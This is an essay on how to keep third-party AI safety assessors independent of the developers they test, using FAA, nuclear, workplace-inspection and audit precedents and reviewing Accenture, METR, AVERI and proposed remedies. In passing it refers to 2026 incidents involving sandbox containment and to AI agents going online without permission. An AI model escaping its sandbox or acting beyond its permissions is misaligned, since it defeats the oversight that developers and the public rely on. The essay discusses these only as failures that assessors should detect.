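The FAA still delegates some safety certification work to Boeing, and in 2025 it renewed Boeing's authority to do that work for three years. In 2019 it stopped Boeing from issuing the final safety certificates for new 737 MAX aircraft, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787. From the end of September 2025 it let Boeing issue some of these certificates again, with Boeing and FAA inspectors taking alternate weeks. If FAA inspectors found many more faults in their weeks than Boeing's did in theirs, the FAA would have a rough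 measure of how far to trust Boeing.

Like Boeing's representatives, AI developers' safety teams know the product best and depend on its maker for their pay. Their position is weaker in one respect, because no regulator has the power to ground the product and they have no formal duty to report to one. If an AI regulator ever delegates testing to developers' staff, then judging by the 737 MAX case, the regulator should also have a say in their pay and dismissal, and repeat some of their work.

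### Nuclear operators who inspect one another

American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, the year of the accident at Three Mile Island. Its teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, visit each plant about every two years and rate it from 1 to 5. INPO shares the ratings with the companies' chief executives but not with the public, and the industry's mutual insurer considers them when setting premiums.

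The political scientist Joseph Rees explained in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) why competitors would submit to this. After Three Mile Island, each company knew that another accident anywhere could turn the public against all of them. The reviewers are also highly competent, since they run reactors themselves. But peer pressure had limits. INPO spent years criticising the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, without much success. In 1987 the government shut the plant down because operators were sleeping in the control room, and INPO wrote bluntly to the company's board. The company replaced its leaders only after that.

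It is hard to say how much safer INPO has made nuclear power, because government regulation became stricter over the same years and no group of plants stayed outside INPO to serve as a comparison. In 2011, the presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill recommended a similar organization for oil drilling, but only as a supplement to a government regulator.

AI developers partly share the nuclear companies' problem, because a disaster caused by one company's model could bring restrictions on all of them. But a power company learns little of commercial value by visiting a reactor several states away, whereas an OpenAI engineer reviewing Anthropic's training run would see what her employer most wants to know. Peer review might work for matters that give no company an advantage, such as sandbox design. The incidents of 2026 showed that several companies would benefit from a demonstration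 that their sandboxes were sealed. Secret ratings would also leave the public relying on the industry's word, as it does now.

### Inspections by lottery in California

Government safety inspectors usually visit workplaces after an accident or a complaint, so the workplaces they inspect tend to be more dangerous than the rest. Comparing the two groups is therefore a misleading way to measure the effect of inspections. California's workplace safety agency also chose some workplaces to inspect at random in industries with many injuries, which let David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson make a fair comparison.

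*Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012) matched 409 inspected workplaces with 409 others that had been eligible for inspection but not chosen. The inspected workplaces went on to have 9.4 percent fewer injuries and 26 percent lower injury costs. The paper found no sign that inspections reduced the businesses' jobs or sales, or made them more likely to fail.

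In this study, the inspectors worked for the state and could impose fines, and the employer chose neither the inspector nor the timing. The study can't separate the effect of the fines from that of the advice, but it does answer the common objection that surprise visits ruin businesses. There are far too few AI developers to repeat the experiment company by company, but a regulator could choose by lottery which of a developer's updates, test environments or teams to examine. It would have to judge the effect by counting lesser failures, such as agents going online without permission, because waiting for enough catastrophes to compare would be unacceptable.

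### The assessors AI companies use now

Anthropic chose its first embedded assessor, Accenture, and pays it directly. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (18 September 2026) says that Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead work on testing models and their safeguards, and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in building capacity over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that nobody has settled how to fund such work. It favours pooled or government money in the long run but wanted to start at once, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

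Accenture also makes money from selling Anthropic's products. In December 2025 the two companies formed the Accenture Anthropic Business Group and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude (Anthropic, 2025). *Accenture, Anthropic strike multi-year partnership to boost AI adoption* (BNN Bloomberg, 2025) quotes Dario Amodei calling it "our largest ever deployment". A month later Accenture agreed to buy Faculty, whose chief executive was to become Accenture's chief technology officer, according to *Accenture Agrees to Buy UK’s Palantir Rival Faculty In AI Push* (Bloomberg, 2026). If Faculty found that Claude was unsafe for businesses, it would be criticising a product that its parent company has built a business group around. NPR noted that neither company's press release on the evaluation partnership mentioned this conflict.

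On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter on what makes an embedded assessor independent. They wrote that, at a minimum, AI companies should not own or govern the assessor, it should not have other significant business with them, and its pay should not depend on its findings. Accenture clearly fails the second condition. It may formally meet the third, since no one has reported payment tied to results, but Anthropic can decline to renew a contract after an unwelcome report, which has much the same effect.

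There are still arguments for Accenture. A huge consulting firm can survive losing one evaluation contract, but a small nonprofit that depends on such contracts could not. Anthropic would also find it awkward to fall out with such an important customer. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* adds that the arrangement isn't exclusive, so other assessors can look at the same systems. But Accenture also plans to evaluate other developers' models, so it has a reason to avoid a reputation for strictness that could put off potential clients.

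METR avoids most of these ties. It refuses money from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of frontier developers. It assessed Claude Opus 5.5 in September under an unpaid agreement, although Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. METR has disclosed that its free use of models and its work with unreleased ones give it a reason to stay on good terms with developers.

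Free use is the easier of these two dependencies to remove. In August METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. The free access used in the Hugging Face investigation was worth about 0.6 percent of that. METR could therefore probably pay for its own use, but donations cannot buy it access to unreleased models.

Relying on donors also creates pressure. Many of METR's donors presumably give because they worry about AI, so a run of reports that found nothing alarming might make it harder to raise another $71 million. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, questions METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR's disagreements with Anthropic are some evidence that it doesn't cover for the company, but they don't show how it would treat Anthropic's rivals.

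AVERI, the auditing institute that tested Gemini, accepts no cash from frontier AI companies or their executives, and took no payment from Google for the test. MINT Research reports that AVERI does accept credits for using models from six companies, including Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. AVERI's Miles Brundage used to lead policy research at OpenAI. A ban on cash still allows smaller favours and old professional ties, and it would be unreasonable to ban those entirely while most people who understand these systems have worked for the companies that build them.

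### Five ways to loosen the ties

Each of the main proposals deals with some of these ties and leaves others alone.

| Remedy | Who pays | Who chooses the auditor | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled funding | A fund that developers pay into | The fund | Dependence on access, and on the industry as a whole |
| Payment without selection | The developer, at a set rate | A regulator or a lottery | Dependence on access |
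| Licensed verification organisations | Usually the developer | The developer, from an approved list | Fees and repeat business |
| An inspector of auditors | Whoever paid before, plus the inspector's funder | Whoever chose before | Every tie, though favouritism becomes riskier |
| Compulsory insurance | The insurer, out of premiums | The insurer | Indifference to losses above the policy limit |

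Koivula and Tlaie propose that leading developers pay 0.05 percent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund run by an independent nonprofit. Companies spending $19 billion to $100 billion would each pay roughly $10 million to $50 million, similar to what the largest American companies pay for financial audits. The fund would choose and pay the assessors, and rotate them so that none worked with the same company for too long.

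A shared fund would make assessors depend on the whole industry instead of one company. Today, an assessor who upsets Anthropic can still work for OpenAI, but if the fund's contributors all resented the same report, they could all stop paying. Voluntary contributions would therefore offer little protection. A compulsory levy collected by the government would be safer.

Brundage has raised both pooled funding and a simpler rule, that "auditees can pay but not select". This rule resembles Gujarat's reform if the regulator also fixes the fee. Otherwise, developers and auditors could bargain over price and quality together. The main objection to assigning auditors at random is that they may lack the right expertise. If a specialist in biological weapons is sent to examine a sandbox, the audit will be independent but of little value. Duflo and colleagues also suggest longer assignments where an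 auditor first has to learn a client's books. A regulator could choose at random among the three or four firms qualified for each kind of work, and keep the chosen firm for two or three years.

Licensed verification organisations have the most political momentum. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire government-licensed private organisations to audit the developers' risk management and report to federal overseers. Connecticut has already approved a pilot with up to five such organisations. Supporters argue that private specialists understand the technology better than civil servants and can update standards faster than a legislature can. Freedman and Hadfield also expect the Act to create a market that attracts engineers and auditors who now work at AI companies.

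But under these schemes, developers would typically choose and pay their verifiers, an objection raised in the Institute for Law and AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. This was a serious problem in Gujarat, where auditors also had licences, minimum qualifications and a rotation rule, and could lose their certificates for lying, yet a third of their clean readings were probably false. The threat of losing a licence deters bad audits only if somebody detects them, so the bill's federal overseers would have to repeat a share of the verifiers' work, and ideally decide which verifier each developer gets. The Illinois audits that begin in 2028 have the same weakness, since developers there will also hire their own auditors.

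An inspector of auditors could do the rechecking. American finance has had one since 2002, a nonprofit board that decides who may audit public companies, investigates those auditors and sets fines. An inspector for AI could rerun some of an assessor's tests and read a random sample of her working papers. It could also plant faults. Duflo and colleagues cite a similar proposal by the economist David Rahman, to change something at random and see whether the monitor reports it.

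Someone would then have to check the inspector, but this chain of checks can be fairly short, because the engineers in Gujarat only had to take occasional readings and had no stake in the results. The more serious objection is that an AI inspector would need the same scarce experts and access as the assessors. The inspector would also need the developer's help to plant a fault in its test system, and a developer that wanted its favourite assessor to look good could tell that assessor where the fault was.

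Insurance would replace some of this supervision with the insurer's financial interest in assessing risk accurately. Koivula and Tlaie describe an early example. After a boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. It became the first of Germany's TÜV inspection bodies. The Institute for Law and AI wants the law to make AI developers buy liability insurance, so that insurers would risk their own capital on their assessments. An insurer that overlooked a weak classifier would have to pay for the break-ins that followed, while a verifier might lose only a client.

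Insurers have little record of past AI disasters on which to base prices, and Freedman and Hadfield argue that insurers first need trustworthy assessments from someone else. A limit on payouts causes a deeper problem. If a policy pays at most $2 billion and a disaster would cost $100 billion, a safeguard that reduced the chance of the disaster by one in 1,000 would save the public $100 million on average but the insurer only $2 million. The insurer would have no financial reason to insist on the safeguard if it cost $50 million. By contrast, an insurer could afford to replace a brewery wrecked by a boiler explosion. For AI, insurance could work well against ordinary hacking and data theft, but governments would still need assessors for disasters that no insurer could pay for.
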